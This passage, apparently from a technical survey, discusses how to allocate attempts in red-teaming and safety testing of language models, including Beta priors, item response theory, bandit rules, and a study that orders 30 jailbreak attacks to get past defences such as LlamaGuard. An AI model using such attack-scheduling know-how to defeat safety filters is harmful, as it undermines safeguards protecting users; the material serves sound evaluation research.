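This left 2,201 conversations and 3,010 distinct harmful aims. A language model trained on the successful conversations then wrote new ones for the remaining aims, and four open models responded to them. The next step depended on the share of verdicts, across all pairs of model and judge, that counted the response as harmful:

- If the share was at least 0.75, the conversation went into the set.
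- If it was lower but the verdicts were mixed, with a standard deviation of at least 0.2, another model rewrote the conversation and it got a second chance.
- Otherwise they discarded it.

A conversation also needed a similarity in meaning of at least 0.5 to its original aim. Song and colleagues retrained the writing model on the accepted conversations and repeated the process, ending with 10,389 conversations covering 2,665 aims.

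A single success is enough to meet the threshold for mixed verdicts. Four models and two judges give eight verdicts, and one success among them produces a standard deviation of about 0.33. The rule therefore discards only conversations that never succeeded or that strayed from their aim. Rewriting the partly successful ones is a good use of a testing budget, since they have already shown that a failure is possible.

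Of the 3,010 aims, 345 have no conversation in MultiBreak's final set. The models have not yet failed on these. Some may be impossible, while others may be requests that these models handle well or that this writing model was bad at pursuing. A developer who tests only on the finished set won't find out which. The selection also changed the mix of topics. Risky medical, legal, financial and technical advice grew from 8% of the aims to 25% of the conversations, while fraud fell from 20% to 9%. Song and colleagues attribute the shift to differences in difficulty between topics. Because the conversations were chosen for making models fail, the average failure rate on MultiBreak can't serve as an estimate for harmful requests in general.

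### When the right response is to decline

A test of abstention uses unanswerable questions, which would be defects in most factual tests, so the tester has to confirm that each one really has no answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists six reasons that questions in AbstentionBench, the collection by Kirichenko and colleagues, have no answer: missing context, an answer nobody knows, a false premise, a subjective question, unclear intent, and an answer that has changed since the model's training. The last reason depends on the model being tested, so the tester may need to recheck those items for each new model.

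The positive control is a confident answer, which the judge should mark as a failure. The judge should look at the final answer and ignore any doubts the model expresses before it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often show signs of recognising that a question is unanswerable and then answer it anyway.

A set made up only of unanswerable questions would give full marks to a model that declines everything. AbstentionBench therefore pairs them with answerable ones, and in the version used for *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, 44.7% of 8,220 questions were unanswerable. The scoring then has to balance wrong answers against unnecessary refusals. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rule with a confidence threshold τ between 0 and 1: a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and declining earns 0.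 If the model's chance of being right is q, answering has an expected score of

q(1 − τ) − (1 − q)τ = q − τ,

so it pays to answer only when q is greater than τ. Dividing everything by 1 − τ gives an equivalent rule that may be easier to explain, with 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of τ/(1 − τ) for a wrong one. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests open models with rules of this kind, including one with a threshold of 0.75 and a penalty of 3 points.

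Suppose τ is 0.5 and 44.7% of the questions are unanswerable. A model that never declines and gets 90% of the answerable questions right scores about zero per question, the same as a model that always declines. If the first model declined all the unanswerable questions and no others, it would score 0.22. The tester should tell the target model which rule applies, since τ affects whether it is better to answer or decline. The tester should also report failures on answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

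Some broken items can be saved by relabelling them. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* suggests labelling impossible medical calculations "N/A" and rewarding models for declining them. This works only if the instructions allow the target model to decline.

### The case against filtering by results

Keeping only the items that one model has already failed can yield more failures per attempt, but it biases the set against that model. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, each giving the same answers on every run, and share ten of their twenty errors. If the tester keeps only the twenty questions that model A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they were equally good on the full list.

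*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect with 18 language models and four sets of questions. Each model was used in turn to remove the questions that were easy for it, and all the models were then tested on the remaining questions. Filtering made the sets harder. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the models' ranking depended on which model was used as the filter, and models built on the same base as the filter did disproportionately badly. The filtered sets also contained more questions on which human annotators disagreed.

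These were small models by current standards, but the mechanism doesn't depend on size. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a related problem in ImageNet-Hard, an image recognition benchmark made up of images that models tend to get wrong. In the part that people relabelled, about 41% of the original labels were wrong. Choosing items that models fail favors anything that causes failures, including wrong labels, which cause them very reliably.

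It is best to filter items on validity instead of model results. *Knowledge After Collapse* describes its audit as outcome-blind, meaning that the decision to keep an item did not depend on how models had done on it. Model results can still help decide which items to read first, as long as items are removed only for faults in the items themselves. Validity checks can also change the mix of items, as the acceptance rates of 42.6% and 83.6% show, so it is worth recording how many items each topic or source loses.

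When a tester has to filter items by how models perform on them, using several models from different developers makes the selection depend less on any one model, but doesn't correct for weaknesses they all share. To account for those, the tester needs a random sample of the unfiltered list, set aside before filtering and tested in the same way as the other items. A developer who only wants to find and fix failures in one model can worry less about fair comparisons, but still needs to know what the filter leaves out.

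The sample can be small. Suppose a filter drops 1,000 items as too easy, and the tester gives a random 60 of them 50 attempts each. If none fails, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the dropped items would fail within 50 attempts. This takes 3,000 attempts instead of the 50,000 needed to test them all, but about 50 of the dropped items could still be vulnerable.

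## Estimating how likely each item is to fail

The best evidence about an item's p comes from a pilot on the target model, using the same attack and judge as the main test. But a short pilot produces no failures on most items with a small p. To tell those items apart, a tester can look for near misses in the responses, use other models' results on the same items, or predict difficulty from an item's text. Each of these measures something slightly different from p, so the tester needs a way to combine them with the pilot results.

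### What a clean record says about p

The usual tool is the Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value of p is. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape, and its average is α/(α + β). The tester chooses a starting curve, the prior, and updates it with the results. After r failures in n attempts, Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + r, β + n − r), the posterior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain that the prior counts for as much as having already seen α failures in α + β attempts. After n clean attempts,

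expected p = α/(α + β + n).

Suppose the prior is Beta(0.4, 4), which gives an expected p of about 0.09. Twenty attempts without a failure change it to Beta(0.4, 24) and lower the expected p to 0.016. If one of the twenty had failed, the expected p would be 0.057. Because the estimate never reaches zero, an item with no failures in the pilot can still receive attempts in the main test, whereas putting its raw failure rate into Neyman's formula would give it none.

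Even with an expected p of only 0.016, an item has about a 48% chance of failing at least once in the next 100 attempts. The next attempt is clean with probability 24/24.4. If it is, the one after that is clean with probability 25/25.4, and so on. Multiplying 100 of these fractions gives 0.52. Putting 0.016 straight into 1 − (1 − p)^100 gives 81%, which is far too high because it ignores the tester's uncertainty about p. The chance that p is below about 0.006 is 50%, and an item with a p that low will often get through another 100 attempts without failing.

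| Clean attempts so far | Expected p | Chance of a failure in the next 100 | Upper limit from the rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 74% | none |
| 20 | 0.016 | 48% | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 34% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 24% | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 4% | 0.003 |

These figures depend heavily on the prior. Beta(1, 10) has the same average as Beta(0.4, 4), but after 20 clean attempts it gives a 77% chance of a failure in the next 100. In a medical example from Winkler and colleagues, none of 167 patients reacted badly to a new drug, and priors that statisticians commonly treat as neutral put the upper limit on the risk anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%. The researchers recommend a prior that reflects what is already known, which for a tester means earlier results on similar items or a distribution fitted to the whole pool of items.

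A Beta prior also gives no weight to p being exactly zero. Suppose the tester thinks that half the items cannot fail and that the rest follow Beta(0.4, 4). After 20 clean attempts, the chance of a failure in the next 100 is then about 16% instead of 48%, and after 100 clean attempts it is 5% instead of 24%. Checking the items beforehand and removing those that cannot fail therefore raises the estimates for the rest. The more such items a tester has removed, the more a clean item deserves further attempts.

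### The rule of three

The last column of the table comes from a rule that needs no prior. After n clean attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. If p were as high as 3/n, n clean attempts would happen only about 5% of the time, since (1 − 3/n)^n is close to e^−3, or 0.05. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for n above 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. At n = 20 it is slightly too cautious, giving 0.15 where the exact limit is 0.14.

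The rule suits a published claim about a single item, because readers who disagree about the prior can still agree on the limit. It is a poor guide to which item to test next. The limit depends only on n, so every item with 20 clean attempts has the same limit, however different the items are. Ranking items by this limit means always testing the least-tested item next.

The rule-of-three limit also misleads when it is used in a further calculation. If 1,000 items have each had 100 attempts without a failure, a tester who uses the limit of 0.03 as p would expect 30 failures from one more attempt on every item. With the Beta(0.4, 4) prior, the expected number is about four. Winkler and colleagues describe a case in which a cautious limit led to a less cautious conclusion. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct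 negatives. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using the expected rate from their posterior gave 5.3%.

The 3 limits the average number of failures in the next n attempts, so it is also a mistake to read it as a limit on the actual number, which can exceed the average by chance. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) make this point in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*. They put the confidence in "no more than three" failures at between 87.5% and 93.75%, and suggest a rule of four instead.

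A tester should use the rule of three to state which failure rates are ruled out when an item has shown no failures, and the posterior to choose which item to test next or predict what more testing will find.

### Near misses

A verdict of "failure" or "no failure" leaves out any other information in the response. A judge that scores harmfulness from 0 to 10 can distinguish a flat refusal from a response that provides half of what the attacker wanted, even though neither counts as a failure.

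Finer scores can reduce the number of attempts needed. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested a method that stops sampling once the estimated score is precise enough. Across nine evaluations of about 200 items, with ten attempts per item, it would have saved 73% of attempts on average with right-or-wrong scoring, 75% with ordered categories and 95% with continuous scores. The tasks may explain part of the gap, since the right-or-wrong evaluations used mathematics and knowledge questions with GPT models, while the others used writing tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

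A precise estimate of the average score also doesn't give a precise estimate of p, because items with the same average can fail at different rates. One item might score 0.3 on every attempt and never fail, while another scores 1 on 30% of attempts and 0 on the rest. Before relying on partial scores, a tester should check on items with known failures that near misses go with a higher p. If they do, the scores can help rank items that have not yet failed.

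The target's own probabilities can be even more informative. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the target answers a multiple-choice question immediately with a single letter, and the tester samples from the unchanged probabilities, then the probabilities of the wrong letters add up to p, the chance of a wrong answer. One query can then show that p is 0.001, when it would take about a thousand attempts to see one failure.

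This is much harder for a harmful request, because countless different responses would count as failures and the probability of any one of them is only a lower limit on p. If the target reasons before it answers, the final probabilities also depend on the reasoning it happened to produce. Developers of closed models often don't reveal these probabilities, a problem that Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) had to work around in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*.

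### Learning from other models' results

Many items have already been tried on other models. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, turns such records into predictions for a new model. It gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that a model passes an item follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

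P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. With a = 1, a model passes 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 95% of the time if it is three units above. In a safety test, "ability" means a tendency to respond safely, and the predicted failure probability is 1 − P. Once a tester has fitted a and b to other models' results, they can estimate the target's θ from a few of its responses, then use the formula to predict p for every item the target hasn't been tested on.

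The same curve shows how much an item reveals about the model's ability. This quantity, called Fisher information, is

a²P(1 − P).

An item's information about a model's ability peaks when the model is equally likely to pass or fail, where it equals a²/4 (a is the item's discrimination). An item that the model fails 1% of the time gives only about a twenty-fifth as much. An adaptive test starts with a rough estimate of ability, gives the model the most informative item, updates the estimate and repeats, so strong models soon get hard items and weak models get easy ones.

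Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted these curves to the results of 102 models, then tested six others at dozens of stages of their training. They measured how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same skill. With 50 items chosen adaptively by their method, Fluid Benchmarking, predictions were off by an average of 8.8 places, compared with 9.1 for 500 random items scored in the usual way. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the method did better than random selection with a fiftieth of the items.

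Adaptive selection also avoided broken items. Adaptively chosen sets of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in random sets. Whether a model passes a mislabelled item has little to do with its ability, so the item's fitted discrimination is low and the test rarely selects it. A tester who looks for high failure rates ends up selecting broken items instead, as the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues showed.

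Later studies report that adaptive testing reduces the number of items needed by varying amounts. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), it needed an average of 58 medical questions from a bank of 2,815 to reach a reliability of 0.90, while random selection needed 89. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends the method to continuous scores and stops testing models once their order is clear. This required 32% fewer items than fixed-length adaptive tests.

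Spagliardi and colleagues tried Fluid Benchmarking on six safety benchmarks. They used Spearman correlation to measure how closely the adaptive test's ranking of ten held-out models matched the full benchmark's ranking. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For five of the benchmarks, the table gives the number of items at which the adaptive test reached 0.90. It never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so the figures for that benchmark are from the largest number of items tried.

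| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Agreement, adaptive | Agreement, best random method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| SimpleSafetyTest | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive selection cuts the number of items needed on AIR-Bench by 99.9%, but most of that reduction comes from redundancy in the benchmark. A random 38 items, a 99.3% reduction, already gave an agreement of 0.93. On HarmBench, adaptive selection did no better than random selection, and on SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items.

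All these savings apply to ranking models, and a tester looking for rare failures needs different items. An item with p = 0.0005 gives about 1/500 of the information of an equally discriminating item with p = 0.5, so an adaptive test would almost never choose it, but ASR@1000 depends mainly on such items. When Spagliardi and colleagues built fixed subsets for reuse, they first dropped items on which nearly all models had responded the same way. This makes sense for ranking, but it removes the requests that every model has refused so far.

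The fitted curves provide little information about those requests anyway. Hofmann and colleagues note that items no model in their sample solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the method can't be used to predict which of them a stronger model would solve first. The same problem applies to items that no model has failed.

The curves describe a group of models, even where they fit well. With one response per model, an item that half the models always fail looks the same as one that every model fails half the time. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item difficulties hold only for the models used to estimate them, and that safety may not be a single trait. A model can be robust to direct requests but vulnerable to instructions planted in a document. Results from earlier models are a reasonable starting point if the target resembles those models and faces the same attack, but a pilot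 is much more useful for a new kind of model or attack.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

A new item has no results from any model, so the tester has to predict its difficulty from its text alone. How accurate that prediction is depends on whether it is meant to capture difficulty for people, for models in general or for one target model under attack. Most of the evidence concerns the first two.

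Medical exams are a good test of how well models can predict which questions people find difficult, because thousands of candidates have answered the questions. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, asked 12 language models to rate 201 questions from the US licensing exam for doctors and 158 from the one for physician assistants. Claude Opus 5 did best, with Spearman correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 between its ratings and the measured difficulty. This corresponds to ordering roughly two out of three pairs of questions correctly, compared with one in two by guessing.

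They also had Claude Opus 5 study hundreds of questions with known difficulty and write a guide to what makes a question hard. With the guide, the models used more of the rating scale, but all five commercial models ranked the questions slightly less accurately on both exams.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, used 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test, labelled easy, medium or hard. On the 217 questions held back for testing, GPT-4.1 reached a correlation of 0.60, and ConvBERT, a much smaller model that they trained on the labelled questions, reached 0.63. Newer models did worse. GPT-5 at its default setting labelled none of the hard questions as hard, and GPT-5.4 labelled fewer than 5% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest that strong models cannot identify what students find difficult because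 the questions are easy for the models. Asking GPT-5 to answer as a weak student helped somewhat.

In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) used the answers of 3,811 to 5,000 models to estimate how difficult questions are for models in general, then tried to predict the difficulty of unseen questions. They report R², the share of the variation in difficulty that the predictions explain. An R² of zero means the predictions are no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative R² means they are worse.

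| Method | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Logic puzzles (BBH) | Common sense (WinoGrande) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on the questions' text | 0.36 | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Hidden states of Gemma 3 4B | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, given ten examples | 0.35 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given ten examples | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Written explanations of difficulty | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.09 |

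Hidden states are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. Here they predicted difficulty less well than a small model trained on the text, although one might hope they would reveal difficulty that the wording doesn't. For the last row, Gemini compared easy and hard questions and proposed explanations, such as "the problem requires several linked calculations". A second model checked which explanations applied to each question, and a simple regression used the results to predict difficulty.

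One explanation for the difficulty of mathematics questions was a wrong answer key. This applied to only 1% of them, but those questions were 3.7 units harder on the logistic scale, which cuts a model's odds of "passing" by a factor of about 40. A predictor trained to find hard items will also learn to find some with wrong answer keys.

Predicting difficulty for a particular model is closer to what a tester needs. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models to predict their own behavior. In one experiment, each model sorted 1,000 MMLU questions, in groups of four, from easiest to hardest for itself. A question counted as harder if the model got it wrong or, among questions with the same result, if it used more tokens. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%, and models that reason before answering did no better than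 those that don't. The reasoning models answered 88% of the questions correctly, so the right order for most of their pairs depended only on token count. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can foresee its own failures.

In another experiment, the models predicted whether they would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some harmless and some harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time. The models' usual mistake was to predict a refusal and then answer. A tester who skipped every request that the target predicted it would refuse would therefore miss some failures that need no attack. Ezra and colleagues did not attack the models, so their results don't show whether a model can predict its failures under attack.

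### How much weight to give a prediction

A tester can include a predicted failure probability p in the Beta prior by setting the prior's mean, α/(α + β), to p. The sum α + β sets how many attempts the prediction counts as. If this sum is too high, a wrong prediction can waste much of the budget.

Suppose a text-based predictor gives p = 0.2 for item A and p = 0.02 for item B, and the tester always tries the item with the higher expected p. If the prediction is weighted as 4.4 attempts, as in the Beta(0.4, 4) example, and item A cannot fail, the tester will make 40 attempts on A before trying B. If the prediction is weighted as one attempt, the tester will switch after about ten.

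Predictions that get only two pairs in three right, and for a different kind of difficulty, don't justify much more than that. The tester can give more weight to results from similar models under the same attack. To decide how much, the tester can make predictions for items with known results and choose the value of α + β that would have predicted those results best.

A prediction that is too low is harder to notice, because an item with a predicted p of 0.001 may never be tested, which would leave the error uncorrected. Testing a random sample of these items, as with items dropped by a filter, would show whether the predictor is missing failures.

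## Moving attempts between items and attack types as results come in

Each item starts with a predicted p, and every attempt updates that estimate. The tester can act on each result immediately or wait and act on many together. Acting immediately uses the newest information, but no attempt can start until the judge has scored the previous one. Waiting lets the tester run large batches in parallel.

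Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to decide how many coins to spend learning which pays best. In adversarial testing, the machines can be items or types of attack, and the two cases need different rules.

### Reallocating once or in rounds

In two-stage allocation, the tester makes the same number of pilot attempts on every item, then divides the rest of the budget once. If the goal is discovery, the tester can drop the items that failed in the pilot and split the remaining attempts equally among the others.

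Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, study an elimination rule for getting at least one correct answer to as many questions as possible. Each round makes one attempt on every remaining item, then drops the items that succeeded. The greedy rule follows the same cycle when all the items look alike at the start.

An example with eight items shows how much these rules help. Two items have p = 0.5, three have p = 0.1 and three cannot fail. The tester has 80 attempts and does not know which item is which. The equal split gives each item ten attempts, and the two-stage rule uses a pilot of five per item.

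| Rule | Failing items found, out of five | Attempts on the three items that cannot fail |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 3.95 | 30 |
| Two-stage | 4.2 | 41 |
| Elimination | 4.4 | 52 |

(All figures are expected values.)

The equal split uses 20 attempts on the two easy items, which need only about four in total to fail, while each item with p = 0.1 has a 35% chance of not failing in its ten attempts. The elimination rule moves the spare attempts to items that have not failed, and most of them go to the three items that cannot fail. The best rule in the table spends the highest share of its attempts on such items, so that share is a poor measure of how good a rule is.

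If the tester had found and removed those three items beforehand, an equal split of 16 attempts each would find about 4.4 failing items, about as many as the elimination rule finds. A tester who removed the three items and then used the elimination rule would find all five failing items about 98% of the time.

Zuo and Zhu prove a general version of this gain. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the elimination rule needs a budget of roughly the sum of 1/p over all items to get a success on every item with high probability, while an equal split needs the number of items multiplied by the largest 1/p. For 100 items with p = 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the first figure is about 519 and the second is 10,000. Two-stage allocation falls in between, because it runs the full pilot on easy items even if the first attempt succeeds. The proof requires every p to be above zero, since no budget is large enough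 under any rule if even one item has p = 0.

In their experiments, Llama-3.1-8B had an average of eight attempts per question on 500 mathematics questions. The share it answered correctly at least once was 11.1 percentage points higher under the rule than under an equal split, which would have needed almost four times the budget to match that result. But the basic rule did poorly on a subset of questions that had gone unsolved in 16 attempts, because the model could not solve many of them at all.

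A variant that favors questions with more varied responses did significantly better on that subset. Questions that stayed unsolved after 500 attempts often drew incomplete or badly formatted responses, which counted as less varied. A similar signal might help with harmful requests, if a target that rewords its refusal each time is closer to failing than one that repeats a stock refusal. Zuo and Zhu did not test this, so the signal needs the same check as near misses do.

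### AdaBoN, a direct test of two-stage allocation

Raman, Asi and Kale (2026) ran the nearest direct test of two-stage allocation across prompts in *AdaBoN*, but their goal was to get the highest-scoring answers from a language model rather than to test it adversarially. A second model, called a reward model, scored each response, and only the best response to each prompt counted.

The two-stage method first generates a pilot batch of responses to every prompt and uses their scores to estimate how much each prompt's best score would rise with more responses. It then assigns the remaining responses one at a time, each to the prompt with the largest expected gain. It uses two stages rather than a fully sequential rule so that the language model runs in only two parallel batches.

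They tested 12 pairings of a language model with a reward model on 50 batches of five prompts, with an average of 120 responses per prompt, 90 of them in the pilot. For each pairing, they measured how often the method's total score beat that of an equal split with the same budget, counting ties as half. Depending on the pairing, the median across batches was between 0.54 and 0.62, where 0.5 would mean no advantage. The method also stayed competitive with equal splits with 20% larger budgets. The advantage generally grew with batch size, by as much as 0.15 for some pairings as batches went from three prompts to 20.

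These gains are modest and may not carry over to a search for failures. A reward model's score can nearly always rise a little, but a judge that returns only 0 or 1 gives the second stage much less information. AdaBoN predicts future scores by sampling from the pilot scores and adding random noise proportional to their spread. If none of the pilot attempts on an item finds a failure, the spread is zero and the item gets no more attempts, as happens with Neyman allocation after a small pilot. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may not suit scores that take only a few values. A tester with a yes-or-no judge could use the Beta posterior instead.

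### Successive halving

Successive halving is a rule for finding the single best option in a large set. The user divides the budget equally among the rounds. In each round, the user tries every surviving option equally often and then drops the worse half. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) used this rule to choose training settings for machine-learning models in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*.

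A budget of 384 attempts across 64 attack types allows six rounds of 64 attempts. Each type gets one attempt in the first round. The 32 types that remain get two each, the next 16 get four, and so on until the last two get 32 each. The winner gets 63 attempts in total, compared with six under an equal split. The proportion dropped each round is adjustable, and the version in *Hyperband* (2016) keeps only the best third by default.

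*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that the method may discard the best options too soon if early rankings don't match later ones. This is likely when successes are rare. Suppose one attack type works on 20% of attempts and the other 63 work on 2%. After one attempt each, nearly all the types have no successes, so chance decides most of the places in the next round. The best type has about a 41% chance of being dropped immediately. Making ten attempts with each type in the first round would cut that to about 7%, but would take 640 attempts.

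Successive halving can help a tester choose one attack to use on a large set of items. It is the wrong rule for choosing which items to test when the goal is to find new failures, because it keeps the items on which the model has failed most often and drops those on which it has not failed yet.

### Thompson sampling

When items are unrelated, the greedy rule is enough for choosing among them, because an item leaves the pool once it has failed and what was learned about its p is no longer useful. Attack types need more exploration because they can be reused on every new item. It can be worth trying a type that looks slightly worse than the current best, in case it proves better for later items.

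In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) show how a greedy rule, which always picks the option with the highest estimated success rate, can get stuck on the worst option. Three options succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, but the user doesn't know this and starts with an estimate of 50% for each. If the worst option happens to succeed on its first two trials, its estimate rises above 50%. With more trials the estimate settles around 70%, still higher than the other two, so the user keeps choosing that option and never learns that the others are better.

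Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, avoids this by adding randomness in proportion to uncertainty. It has four steps:

1. For each option, draw a random value from the current Beta posterior of its success rate.
2. Try the option with the highest value.
3. Update that option's posterior with the result.
4. Repeat with new random values.

Suppose two options have had a thousand trials each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third has had five trials with two successes. The greedy rule would always choose the first option. Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the best given the results so far, which is about 82% for the first, 18% for the third and almost zero for the second. A simpler method, ε-greedy, usually chooses the option with the best record but sometimes chooses one at random. When it chooses at random, it is as likely to choose the second option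 as the third, although more trials of the second would be useless.

### Scheduling thirty attacks

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* applies these ideas to a fixed library of 30 attacks. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2 on 100 harmful requests each. They made up to five attempts per request, stopping at the first success. They repeated the GPT-5.2 test with three defences. Backtranslation tries to recover the real intent behind a disguised request, SmoothLLM checks whether an attack survives small changes to its wording, and LlamaGuard is a separate safety model that screens the conversation.

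Past success rates came from 50 other requests. The researchers compared four policies for choosing the order of the attacks:

- The fixed ranking always uses the order of past success rates.
- The guided ranking uses a language model, GPT-4o, to reorder the attacks for each request. It considers past success rates and descriptions of the attacks and the target.
- Thompson sampling starts from past success rates and updates them with the results on earlier requests.
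- The combined policy adjusts the guided ranking using the results on earlier requests.

For Thompson sampling, an attack with a past success rate of r starts with

α = 5r + 1 and β = 5(1 − r) + 1.

Each success then adds one to α, and each failure adds one to β. An attack that used to work 60% of the time starts at Beta(4, 3), with an expected success rate of 0.57. If it then fails ten times in a row, the posterior is Beta(4, 13) and the expected rate is 0.24. The old record counts as only five attempts, so new results soon outweigh it. Before each request, the policy draws one value from each attack's distribution and sorts the attacks by these values. It keeps that order until the request is finished.

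The combined policy gives an attack 30 points for first place in the guided ranking, 29 for second and so on, then adds

log[(1 + successes) / (1 + failures)].

Ten failures without a success cost an attack about 2.4 points, so feedback moves it down by only two or three places.

The table gives the percentage of requests for which an attack on GPT-5.2 succeeded within five attempts. For the last two policies, this percentage is an average over five different orders of the requests.

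| Policy | No defence | Backtranslation | SmoothLLM | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | 77 | 62 | 51 | 19 |
| Guided ranking | 79 | 67 | 54 | 28 |
| Thompson sampling | 77.6 | 62.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| Combined | 79.8 | 67 | 55 | 34.6 |

Without a defence, the choice of policy hardly affects how many requests fail within five attempts. With LlamaGuard, the share that fail under the fixed ranking drops from 77% to 19%, and the combined policy finds almost twice as many failures as the fixed ranking. The old success rates were no longer a good starting estimate, because the attack that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten and the one that had ranked seventh became the most successful.

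Stale rankings explain only part of the fall. The combined policy also did far worse with the defence than without it, so LlamaGuard probably blocks many requests whatever the order of attacks. With the defence in place, the combined policy scored 15.6 points higher than the fixed ranking, so better ordering can recover at least that much. A policy that adapted faster might recover more.

When the old ranking is still good, exploring other attacks lowers the success rate of the first attempt. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the first attack succeeded on 92% of requests under the fixed ranking and on 86.2% under Thompson sampling. On Gemma-4-26B, the figures were 59% and 49.8%. But on GPT-5.2 with no defence and no past success rates, Thompson sampling succeeded within five attempts on 64% of requests, compared with 19% for a random order. A tester should therefore trust a recent ranking from the same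 target and defence, and rely more on feedback after either has changed.

Thompson sampling's success rate also depends on the order of the requests, since early results affect later choices. Across five orders, its success rate within five attempts varied by 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the target and defence. The combined policy's rate varied by at most 2 points. A single run of Thompson sampling on 100 requests is therefore too noisy to establish a difference of a few points between policies.

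Stopping at the first success also biases the feedback. The second attack is tried only on requests where the first attack failed. Those requests are harder, so the second attack's success rate understates how well it would do if the tester moved it to first place.

The guided policies also require more computation. For each request on GPT-5.2 without a defence, the ranking model processed about 11,900 tokens, while the attacks themselves used about 2,400 under the combined policy. Most of the ranking model's input was the same for every request, so a cache could supply about 90% of it. The extra computation gained almost nothing on an easy target such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the fixed and guided rankings both succeeded on 99% of requests.

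### Where the attempts went

The study's tables also show how much of the budget went to requests on which no attempt succeeded. They give the average number of attempts per request, counting five for each of these requests. Under LlamaGuard with the fixed ranking, the average was 4.55, or 455 attempts in all. The 81 requests on which no attempt succeeded accounted for 405 of those attempts, or 89%. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the average under the fixed ranking was 1.14, and the only such request accounted for five of 114 attempts, or about 4%.

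Better ordering reduces this waste only slightly. Under LlamaGuard, the combined policy spent 327 of its 389 attempts (84%) on requests that never failed. It may be impossible to make the model fail on some of these requests. But the combined policy succeeded on about 16 more requests than the fixed ranking did, so at least that many of the 81 requests that never failed under the fixed ranking can fail within five attempts if the right attacks come early enough.

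All four policies only reorder the attacks within each request. If the first attack succeeds, the other four attempts go unused instead of moving to another request. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this left 386 of the 500 possible attempts unused, with one request still unbroken. Under LlamaGuard, the fixed ranking left only 45 attempts unused and 81 requests unbroken, enough for about half an extra attempt per unbroken request.

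Reusing saved attempts therefore helps least on the hardest targets, where few items fail early enough to save any. On those targets, the tester would have to give some requests fewer than five attempts to give others more. The elimination rule gives no basis for choosing which, because it treats all items without a failure alike. The tester would need other information to distinguish them, such as near misses or a different prior for each topic.

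### Collapse onto one kind of failure

A rule that allocates attempts by counting every success tends to return to whatever worked before, so the success rate can rise while the tester learns little. Attempts can become concentrated in this way on a few items, attack types or topics.

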